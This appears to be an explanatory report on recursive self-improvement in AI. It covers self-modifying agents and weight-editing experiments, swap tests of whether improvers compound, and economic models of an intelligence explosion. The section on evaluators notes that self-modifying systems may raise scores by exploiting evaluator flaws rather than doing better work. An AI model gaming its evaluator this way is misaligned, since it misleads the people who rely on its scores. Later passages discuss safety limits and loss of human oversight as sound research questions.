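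OpenAI also scores its models on what it calls an RSI (recursive self-improvement) index, which covers tasks such as debugging research systems, optimising training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July 2026, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so the score can't be read as the percentage of tasks the model passed or as a measure of how close OpenAI is to recursive self-improvement.

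The index doesn't measure compounding either. The 16-point rise shows that the newer model is better at AI development, but human researchers could have produced the whole improvement. To show compounding, OpenAI would have to trace part of the gain to changes GPT-5.5 made, then show that those changes made the next round of improvement easier. This is a stricter requirement than helping with research, and programs that rewrite themselves are the most direct attempt to meet it.

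### Is research judgement one more skill?

Research judgement is the ability to choose worthwhile problems, pick promising experiments and know which results to trust. People disagree about how useful the rest of research is without it.

Anthropic argues that AI can drive a lot of progress even if its judgement stays poor. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress between them is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work. Anthropic thinks large-scale research depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets the results. If people set the direction, which is a small fraction of the work, and AI does the rest, each person can steer far more research.

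Incremental research also needs judgement, which is a problem for this argument. SDPO is an incremental advance that changes how a model learns from its mistakes without changing the basic design, yet the agents in InnovationEval neither found it nor reproduced its full gain. Someone who makes a model bigger and sees ten things break has to decide which to fix first and whether the fix worked.

Poor judgement also wastes computing power, which cheap AI labour can't replace. Suppose one in ten of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an agent's. To get ten successes, the researcher needs about 100 experiments and the agent about 500. If experiments need very little computing power, the agent's speed easily makes up for this. If each takes thousands of GPU-hours, the agent becomes very expensive to use. Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas and tools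 than they can pursue, which suggests that choosing among them is becoming more important as AI makes the other work easier.

More ambitiously, Anthropic claims that judgement may be a skill like any other, which AI fails at for a time and then learns. It points out that models once struggled to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff give it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although a Claude model did the scoring.

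Jokes may be a misleading comparison, since a reader can tell within seconds whether an explanation of one is right. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and nobody learns what would have happened if the team had picked another. This makes it hard to use reinforcement learning, which needs many scored attempts. Small decisions are easier to score. The sessions in Anthropic's next-step test lasted long enough to show which choices had worked well, so a developer could train a model on similar examples. AI systems may therefore get better at choosing the next hour's work well before they get better at choosing what to work on for a year.

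AI researchers are divided on whether AI systems will produce ideas that change a field, and on whether such ideas differ only in degree from what models do now. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports interviews in which 12 of the 21 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected present scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. Those who doubted that recursive self-improvement was near most often said that general intelligence may need a sudden breakthrough that gradual improvement won't produce. Anthropic thinks a barrier of this kind is unlikely but doesn't rule it out. It says that if more computing power and data can't produce judgement, progress would have to wait for a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer.

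A company could directly test how well agents choose projects, separately from how well they carry them out. Experienced researchers would pick half of a set of projects and agents the other half. The same agents would then carry out all of them with the same computing budget, without knowing who had chosen which. If the agents' choices led to equally useful results, that would suggest models can learn research judgement. If their choices did consistently worse while the researchers' projects succeeded, carrying out projects faster would be of limited help.

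## Do systems that modify themselves get better at improving?

Most self-modifying systems run the same loop. A program proposes a change, runs the changed version and scores the result. It keeps the change if the score is good enough, discards it if not, and starts again. A language model usually writes the proposals, while a test suite or some other evaluator does the scoring. Systems differ mainly in what they may change:

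| What the loop changes | Example | What lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | A model criticises and rewrites its own draft | Nothing, once the task is over |
| Memory | Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each new skill as code | Notes or saved programs |
| Scaffold | The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own tools and instructions | A new version of the agent |
| Training data | R-Zero writes problems and trains on them | A retrained model |
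| Weights (a model's parameters) | A model edits its own numbers directly | An edited model |
| Infrastructure | AlphaEvolve speeds up the code that trains models | Cheaper training for later models |
| Chips | Models help engineers design processors | Better hardware, once a factory has made it |

All of these loops can produce a better system, but in recursive self-improvement the improver, the part that proposes the changes, must get better too. R-Zero lacks this feature. According to Huxiu, it makes two copies of a model, one to write problems and one to solve them. The writer earns the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, which keeps the problems from being too easy or too hard. A model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks this way, but people had designed the training method, and it never changed. After a few rounds, the model's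 own answers, which served as the answer key, became less reliable and its performance fell.

### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that improves its own methods is older than language models. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, which worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb. Its heuristics could edit one another, so it could revise old rules and invent new ones. In 1981 EURISKO designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. Lenat had sifted the program's ideas along the way, and he credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

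In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a much stricter design, the Gödel machine. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that it can expect to do better with the change than without it. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, note that such proofs are generally impractical. A proof needs an exact mathematical description of the program, its surroundings and its goal. Nobody has one for a language model repairing a company's software, where even rewording an instruction can have effects that can be discovered only by running the model.

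Present systems therefore test their changes instead of proving that they help. Unlike a proof, which would hold in every situation that fits its assumptions, a test covers only the tasks in it, and a useless change can pass by luck.

### Faster code and better chips

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to search for better algorithms. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further proposals. The method can be applied to any problem whose solutions a computer can score.

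One of those problems came from Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve made an important piece of matrix-multiplication code, called a kernel, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%, according to Huxiu. The two figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only that much.

The result is a feedback loop in which Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's proposals and AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training more efficient. But the effect is tiny. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 1% gain equals about a day and a half of progress. The result also doesn't show that more efficient training led to a Gemini that found the next improvement more easily.

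AI-assisted chip design could have a larger effect, but each round of improvement takes longer because a factory has to make the chip before any model can run on it. According to Huxiu's survey *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026), OpenAI reports improvements of up to about 14% in power, performance and area, the usual measures of a chip design.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

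The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the loop to coding agents. It keeps an archive of versions of an agent. In each round it picks one version, which reads its own code and the records of its failures and then rewrites part of itself. The new version attempts a coding benchmark and joins the archive if it runs. Low scorers stay too, because their descendants sometimes outperform those of the current leader.

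Huxiu reports that the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. Its changes to itself included more precise tools for editing code and a way to generate several solutions and compare them. Getting better at coding may also have made it better at improving itself, since rewriting an agent is a coding task. When the researchers had the original version make all the modifications, the SWE-bench score reached only 39.0%.

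This reasoning doesn't apply to other subjects. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at changing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed, human-written procedure to decide what the agent should try to improve. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes in one program, and can edit both.

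AIDE², built by the start-up Weco, works on agents that do AI research. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent repeatedly edits code to raise a public score, for example by training a more accurate model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The outer loop grades each version a by its average private score over T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

The research agent has no access to the private scores r, which come from data held back from it. Every version also gets the same budget for each task, so no version can score higher just by using a larger one.

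Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version explored several strategies in parallel, while the first version had mostly refined its best solution so far. The final version also kept its working notes short, which made its typical prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark.

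Seven retained changes are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens when no proposal helps and scores differ only by independent random errors. The first proposal has a one-in-two chance of beating the original, the second has a one-in-three chance of being the best so far, and so on. For 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

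1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

In two further runs of AIDE², one accepted two changes and the other four, no more than this calculation predicts by chance. There is better evidence of improvement from four benchmarks that were not used to select the changes. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any used for selection.

AIDE² drew on the two years of engineering it is compared with, because the human-engineered agent did the rewriting. Each retained version became the starting point for the next rewrite, but the agent in the outer loop stayed the same for all eight days. The run shows that an AI system can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent would have made further improvements any faster.

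### A model that edits its own weights

Rewriting a scaffold leaves the model unchanged. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let models edit their own weights without training. Each model received its graded answers to practice problems and could read its weights, write code to change them, and test the edited version against the original. The software blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out every change itself.

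An open model with 27 billion parameters noticed that most of its wrong answers were unfinished, though its finished answers were usually right. It compared its internal states in the two cases and found a direction, u, along which they differed. It then changed two of its weight matrices, each written W here, as follows:

W ← W − 0.05**uu**ᵀW

The formula removes 5% of what each matrix contributes along that direction. On new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

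Fan and colleagues then added a final check on reserved problems and ran eight more sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in the other three. The best edit changed a single setting throughout the model and raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%.

With this edit, fewer answers reached the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes. On one problem, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times until it reached the limit. The gain is real but may come more from stopping in time than from better reasoning. A fair comparison would include simpler remedies, such as software that detects and interrupts repetition.

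Each of the eight sessions also started from the original weights, and no edited model went on to edit itself again. The experiment therefore shows that a model can make a lasting improvement to its weights, but it doesn't test whether that improvement helps the model make the next one.

Smaller models from the same family failed. The one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted a change that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Even the largest model had trouble telling which of its changes were useful. In another experiment, it repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. It correctly identified the damaged matrix but also altered 19 undamaged ones. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%.

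### The swap test

An ordinary run can't show whether the improver got better, because the system and its improver change together. In an example from Chen and colleagues, systems A and B have the same score, but any improver can add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B, perhaps because B has an obvious fault. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one looks eight times as good, even though both improvers are equally able.

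The decisive experiment is therefore the compounding test, in which the old and new improvers start from identical copies of a system with equal budgets. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it couldn't, which is less strict because the two runs are working on different systems after the first round. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) made a similar comparison on a task called Combat, where an agent scored 1.326 when its improver could evolve and 1.207 when it couldn't. Such results show that letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but not that the later improver would outperform the earlier one from the same starting point.

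Few studies have run the stricter experiment. Chen and colleagues examined 90 that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, of which 26 claim a better improver. Twenty-three of those made some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test with equal budgets. AIDE²'s developers also ran one, without claiming that their improver had got better. The results are mixed:

| System | What the swap test compared | Result |
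|---|---|---|
| STOP | Original and self-improved versions of a program that improves programs | The new version did better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| Sivia | Original and trained methods of updating an agent's skills | The trained method did better |
| MASS | Two generations of a model that designs workflows | The second generation did better |
| MetaRSI | Original and updated improvers of a language model and its scaffold | The updated improver added 7.2 points, the original 4.9 |
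| AIDE² | A discovered research agent and the human-engineered one that had discovered it | Inconclusive |

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. The MetaRSI loop can change a model's training data, scaffold or weights, and another layer revises the policy for choosing among these changes. In the swap test, the updated improver produced a gain almost 50% larger than the original's. Over five rounds, the system gained a total of 26.2 points when it kept updating its improver and 20.7 when it didn't.

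In both cases, however, the gains shrank from round to round. They fell to 1.5 points or less in the fourth round without updates and in the fifth round with them. The better improver delayed the slowdown but didn't prevent it. This is evidence that a system can get better at improving, but not that its progress accelerates.

Weco's swap test gave a less clear result. The discovered agent and the human-engineered one each made three runs of 50 steps as the improver, starting from the agent that AIDE² had retained at step 47. On average, the discovered agent finished at 0.780 and the human-engineered one at 0.782. The discovered agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the other, but the runs varied too much to show that it was really faster. Srikanth and colleagues say a conclusive test would be prohibitively expensive.

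Two other studies come close to a swap test. *RSIFlow* (2026) had successive versions of its improver work on the same initial agent and found that evolving the improver helped. *Hyperagents* tested whether skill at improving carries over to new kinds of tasks. Agents evolved on paper review and robot reward design were then good at producing agents that grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues don't count this as a swap test because the part that does the task was transferred along with the improver. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* reports a further experiment that separates the two and attributes nearly all the benefit to the improver. It also states that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

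Weaker models may fail to improve themselves because they can't yet tell a useful change from a harmful one. STOP's improved program helped only with GPT-4, and only the largest model in the weight-editing experiment could improve itself. If that is the reason, failures with older models are weak evidence about newer ones.

### What the evaluator can check

A self-improvement loop can improve only what its evaluator can score. Tan and colleagues counted 55 such loops across 22 fields. In 53 of them, the evaluator could run a test, compare an answer with a key, use a simulation or try to reproduce a published result. The two exceptions were in robotics and law. Models can answer many questions about economics, history and philosophy, but those fields had no loops because it is hard to check whether a new argument in them is good.

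Even where scoring is easy, a self-modifying system may raise its score by exploiting flaws in the evaluator instead of doing better work. It may also learn quirks of the tasks it is scored on. Chen and colleagues cite the Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding system whose accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it used for selection. The same changes added only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks.

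Checking is expensive as well. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how many tokens agents spend on improving themselves and how many on their actual tasks. They gave six methods the same sequences of programming and terminal tasks, 194 in all, using two models. The simplest method that learned anything kept one short page of notes, which a model revised every four tasks after reading about recent failures. It never tested whether a revision helped. Averaged over the four combinations of model and task type, with tokens added up, the results were as follows:

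| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 54.5% | 932 million |
| Simple notes | 59.2% | 951 million |
| ReasoningBank (stores strategies) | 53.6% | 996 million |
| Meta-Harness (rewrites the scaffold) | 57.1% | 2,553 million |
| RRSI (rewrites the scaffold, with limits on changes) | 55.0% | 2,727 million |
| EvoSkill (writes reusable skills) | 55.4% | 3,036 million |

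The last three methods used more tokens to improve themselves than to do the tasks, and 74.8% to 93.6% of the tokens used for improvement went to checking proposed or existing versions. In one sequence of 89 tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had and 182 million to do the tasks.

The simple notes did about as well as the best of the elaborate methods while using roughly a third of the tokens. On one sequence they led Meta-Harness by 78.7% to 77.5%, a difference of a single task. A complicated self-improving system therefore needs to beat simple notes before its developers can credit its added complexity.

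The sequences were also short, which puts methods that use many tokens up front at a disadvantage. On that same sequence, Meta-Harness used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the notes did, after using 578 million to make improvements. If that difference held, Meta-Harness would have used fewer tokens overall after about 1,700 tasks. One person's assistant would take a long time to do that many tasks, but a product with millions of users would do them quickly. Researchers are also finding ways to test less. A method called ELITE combines the best parts of several proposed agents by reading their code, without running each on the tasks. Huxiu reports that it scored 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, after a search that took about a ninth as long.

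### Proposed levels of self-improvement

Several groups have proposed scales for judging how far self-improvement has gone. Weco's has four levels, which Huxiu describes as follows:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI can run the loop, but people make improvements faster by hand |
| 1 | Self-improvement is better value than human research and development |
| 2 | The improved agent is itself a better improver |
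| 3 | Progress keeps getting faster on the same budget |

Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE². A different scale, from Huxiu's survey, runs from L0 to L4 and depends largely on which part of the system AI changes, with scaffolds at L2 and weights at L3. The weight-editing model therefore ranks above AIDE² on that scale, even though AIDE² built each change on the last and the weight-editing model started afresh every time. Changing a deeper part of a system doesn't make the process more recursive. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a third scale, from researchers in China, with five levels based on how far AI directs its own development, with people leading at the lower ones.

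The distinction also matters for safety policy. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A swap test is one possible dividing line. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel would count as routine development, while a system whose new versions kept winning swap tests would not. But a rule that required such proof might take effect too late, because the tests are expensive and real improvements can be hard to distinguish from chance.

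### The systems on the five tests

| System | Constraint | Transfer | Fair comparison | Retention | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | Slightly reduces the cost of training | Works in real training runs | Beat the kernel already in use | Yes | Not shown |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Reduces the human work of designing agents | Mainly within coding | Beat a version with a fixed improver | Yes | Suggestive, without a swap test |
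| AIDE² | Reduces the human work of designing research agents | Four new benchmarks, all with clear scores | Matched or beat a human-engineered agent with equal budgets per task | Yes | Inconclusive swap test |
| Weight editing | Changes a model without a training run | New mathematics problems | Beat the unedited model, but not simpler remedies | Within the edited model, but not between sessions | Not tested |
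| MetaRSI | Automates the choice of what to improve | New coding and science problems | Beat fixed schedules with equal budgets | Yes | Passed one swap test, but gains shrank |

These systems do best at retention, since code and weights are easy to save. Transfer is weaker than it may appear from the table, because every task had a score that a computer could calculate. None of the systems had to decide which problem was worth solving, the part of research that people still mostly do.

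*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, concludes that systems can improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but have not shown reliable acceleration. MetaRSI's result fits that conclusion. To show acceleration, researchers would need to run a swap test for each new generation and find that the improver's advantage over its predecessor kept growing from one generation to the next.

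## Would AI-driven research keep accelerating or slow down?

MetaRSI's improver got better at making improvements, but its gains still shrank from round to round. If AI systems took over all of AI research, their progress might slow in the same way, or each advance might bring the next one sooner. Good argued in 1965 that progress would speed up, because designing machines is an intellectual activity and a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could therefore design better machines than people can. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'," he wrote.

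*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, even if AI research were fully automated. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may run short of something that AI can't supply quickly, such as computing power.

### One-off and self-feeding speed-ups

If AI doubles researchers' speed but then provides no further speed-up, the pace of progress doubles once and there is no reason to expect further acceleration. AI-driven research keeps accelerating only if the better models it produces speed up research again.

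A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 shows the difference. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let L be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of S is proportional to

L^λ × S^(−β)

Here λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

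While people do the research, L grows only when companies hire. If AI does all of it, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L rises in step with S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio r = λ/β therefore decides the outcome, with acceleration when r is above 1. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 1, the results are:

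| Who does the research | β | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.7 | 12 months | 19.5 | 31.7 |
| Twice as many people | 0.7 | 6 months | 9.7 | 15.8 |
| AI systems (r = 1.43) | 0.7 | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| AI systems (r = 0.83) | 1.2 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 |

Doubling the human workforce halves the time needed for every doubling of S, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. With AI researchers and the same β, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. At that rate, S would become infinite after about 64 months, so the model must stop applying before then.

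The model assumes that AI does all of the research, whereas people still choose most of the problems. It also treats better software as more researchers of the same ability. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making each copy smarter.

A company has to design, train and check a new model before that model can help with the next one. If this cycle never takes less than three months, there can be at most four cycles a year, and progress can't become infinitely fast however much each cycle improves the software. It could still be extremely fast. If software improved 2-fold in the first three-month cycle, 4-fold in the second and 16-fold in the third, it would be 128 times better after nine months.

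Finally, the model sets no upper limit on growth. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually levels off into an S-shaped curve well before reaching infinity. They add that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over, because it also describes human research. When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates for several fields in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

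| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The first five estimates come from Epoch AI. For image recognition, its analysts compared falls in the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard with growth in the number of researchers in the field. The last estimate, 4, is much rougher. It is the typical algorithm's yearly efficiency gain, about 28%, divided by the yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7%.

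Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at about 1 to 4. They set this range above most of the separate estimates because those leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because computing power had been growing throughout the years they studied. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range allows for either an explosion or a slowdown.

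Even if progress eventually slows, it could be very fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months. If r is 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if human staff and training compute stopped growing. They divide the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI adds to research effort, more effort yields better algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating.

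The economists calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That gain has been rising but is still below the threshold. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose", and the 9% may also be too high, since people have overestimated how much AI speeds them up. Still, the two economists find none of the reasons to expect a slowdown overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

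### Feedback too weak to sustain itself

Feedback can be important even when it is too weak to keep progress accelerating. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes its strength with a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and release. σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75 and each gain leads to a smaller one.

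Even shrinking gains add up. If R stayed at 0.5, an improvement of one unit would lead to another half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. Burtsev simulates the effect for a research approach with a fixed limit, placing AGI halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80% of the way. The table gives the highest value that R reaches in each scenario, calculated from Burtsev's formula:

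| Feedback strength (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, R never gets near 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner. The difference is so large partly because progress without feedback is very slow near the limit. These dates aren't forecasts, since Burtsev set the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys and chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour.

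R doesn't depend on the speed of research. In the basic version of the model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress is not evidence that the process is self-sustaining. The roughly twofold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic could have happened with R above or below 1.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's work. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Measuring only one company could therefore miss a feedback loop across the industry.

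### What might hold the loop back

A million AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other preliminary training, and 10% for final training runs. Some of the progress that estimates of r attribute to researchers may therefore have come from computing power.

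Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also stop unpromising experiments early and test ideas on small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But tests on small models may not show how well some of the best ideas work on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which training efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones.

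Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers' labour can replace computing power for experiments, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at the automation of just 13% of tasks. This assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for slow growth in the work only people can do. If it can't, each extra AI worker adds less than the one before, and growth trails off unless AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

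Research also tends to get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Davidson estimates that for AI chips from 2006 to 2022, the cost of computing power halved about five times for each doubling of total research spending, though this estimate may be somewhat high. Chips kept improving despite harder problems because companies kept spending more on research. For automated research to keep improving in the same way, its supply of AI labour would need to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

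No field can keep r above 1 forever, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be just above human ability. They concede that returns could fall faster once the stock of chips stops growing, because each increase in computing power has so far given researchers new easy improvements to find.

Some work takes time however capable the researcher. Training a leading model, for example, can take months. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain might make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain to put toward a larger model. But factories and power supplies can't expand as quickly as software improves. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, but the world has only twice as much as AGI needs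 when it arrives. The hardware shortage then delays superintelligence even though the software keeps improving.

The need for physical experiments could also limit what the resulting AI is good at. Toner and colleagues note that in many fields even the best experts learn by trial and error, using each result to plan the next test. Simulations can replace some of these tests, but it isn't clear how many. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving algorithms, where results are easy to score, long before it outdid biologists or engineers. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration. AI research would speed up, but it wouldn't produce superintelligence until the gains spread to other fields.

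Governments and companies might also slow the process deliberately. Eth and Davidson propose that companies commit to staying below some pace, such as five times the recent rate of software progress, unless they have specific safeguards. They also suggest people might tighten limits when progress seemed too fast and relax them when it seemed too slow, as governments did with COVID lockdowns. These adjustments could keep growth roughly steady even if r were above 1.

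But Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate their research as fast as they can. Limits on chips alone might not be enough either, since software could still improve 30-fold in under a year with r at 0.7. Companies would also need to decide when to act. Anthropic has a threshold for the overall pace of its progress, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the company hasn't said what level of automation, or what loss of human oversight, would trigger limits.

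### Why the same evidence convinces both sides

At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), most participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to extremely advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off. The January 2026 report on the workshop traces the disagreement to different pictures of how automation unfolds:

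- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, which becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive as human research.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share, but research yields too little to keep the gains compounding.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, while others that it can't do, such as devising new research programmes, hold back the whole.
- **Expanding pie:** People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they remain essential even if progress is fast.

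In all four cases, AI at first takes over more tasks and research gets faster. Suppose agents learn to run most experiments without help. Someone who expects an explosion will think this helps automate the remaining tasks sooner. A person who expects a slowdown may reply that running experiments was unusually easy to specify and check, so the field has only reached the harder tasks sooner. If both had given this result a 90% chance in advance, seeing it should not change either person's mind about who is right.

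Settling the matter would take a result that the two sides predict differently. For example, they could forecast how many hours researchers will spend, a year from now, on work that AI can't do. Those hours should shrink towards zero if there is an explosion, whereas new tasks should fill them if the expanding pie view is right.

### Indicators that could separate them

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. The table shows how six of them could help to separate the two views, along with the productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimate:

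| Indicator | Evidence for lasting acceleration | Evidence for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Falls faster each year without faster growth in staff or chips | Falls no faster, although AI does more of the research |
| Researchers' use of time | Work that only people can do keeps shrinking | People keep moving to new tasks that AI can't do |
| Distribution of computing power | A growing share runs AI researchers, and results keep pace | AI researchers wait for chips to run experiments |
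| Share of research spending that goes on computing | Rises along with research output | Rises while research output stays flat |
| Number of researchers | Falls while progress speeds up | Must keep rising to sustain progress |
| AI's part in major decisions | AI chooses research programmes, and the choices turn out well | People still have to make or correct these choices |
| Research productivity gained per point of AI ability | Climbs past about 15% | Stays near 9% or falls |

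No single row is enough. Headcount could be slow to reflect a change, because a company might keep its researchers to check AI's work after they had stopped contributing ideas. Spending is also ambiguous. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI roughly quadrupled in cost between early July and late August 2026, but researchers may not have discovered four times as much. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

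Much of the data needed to answer this question is private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. They ask companies to publish that figure, along with how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and what share of technical advances AI produced. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive measures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

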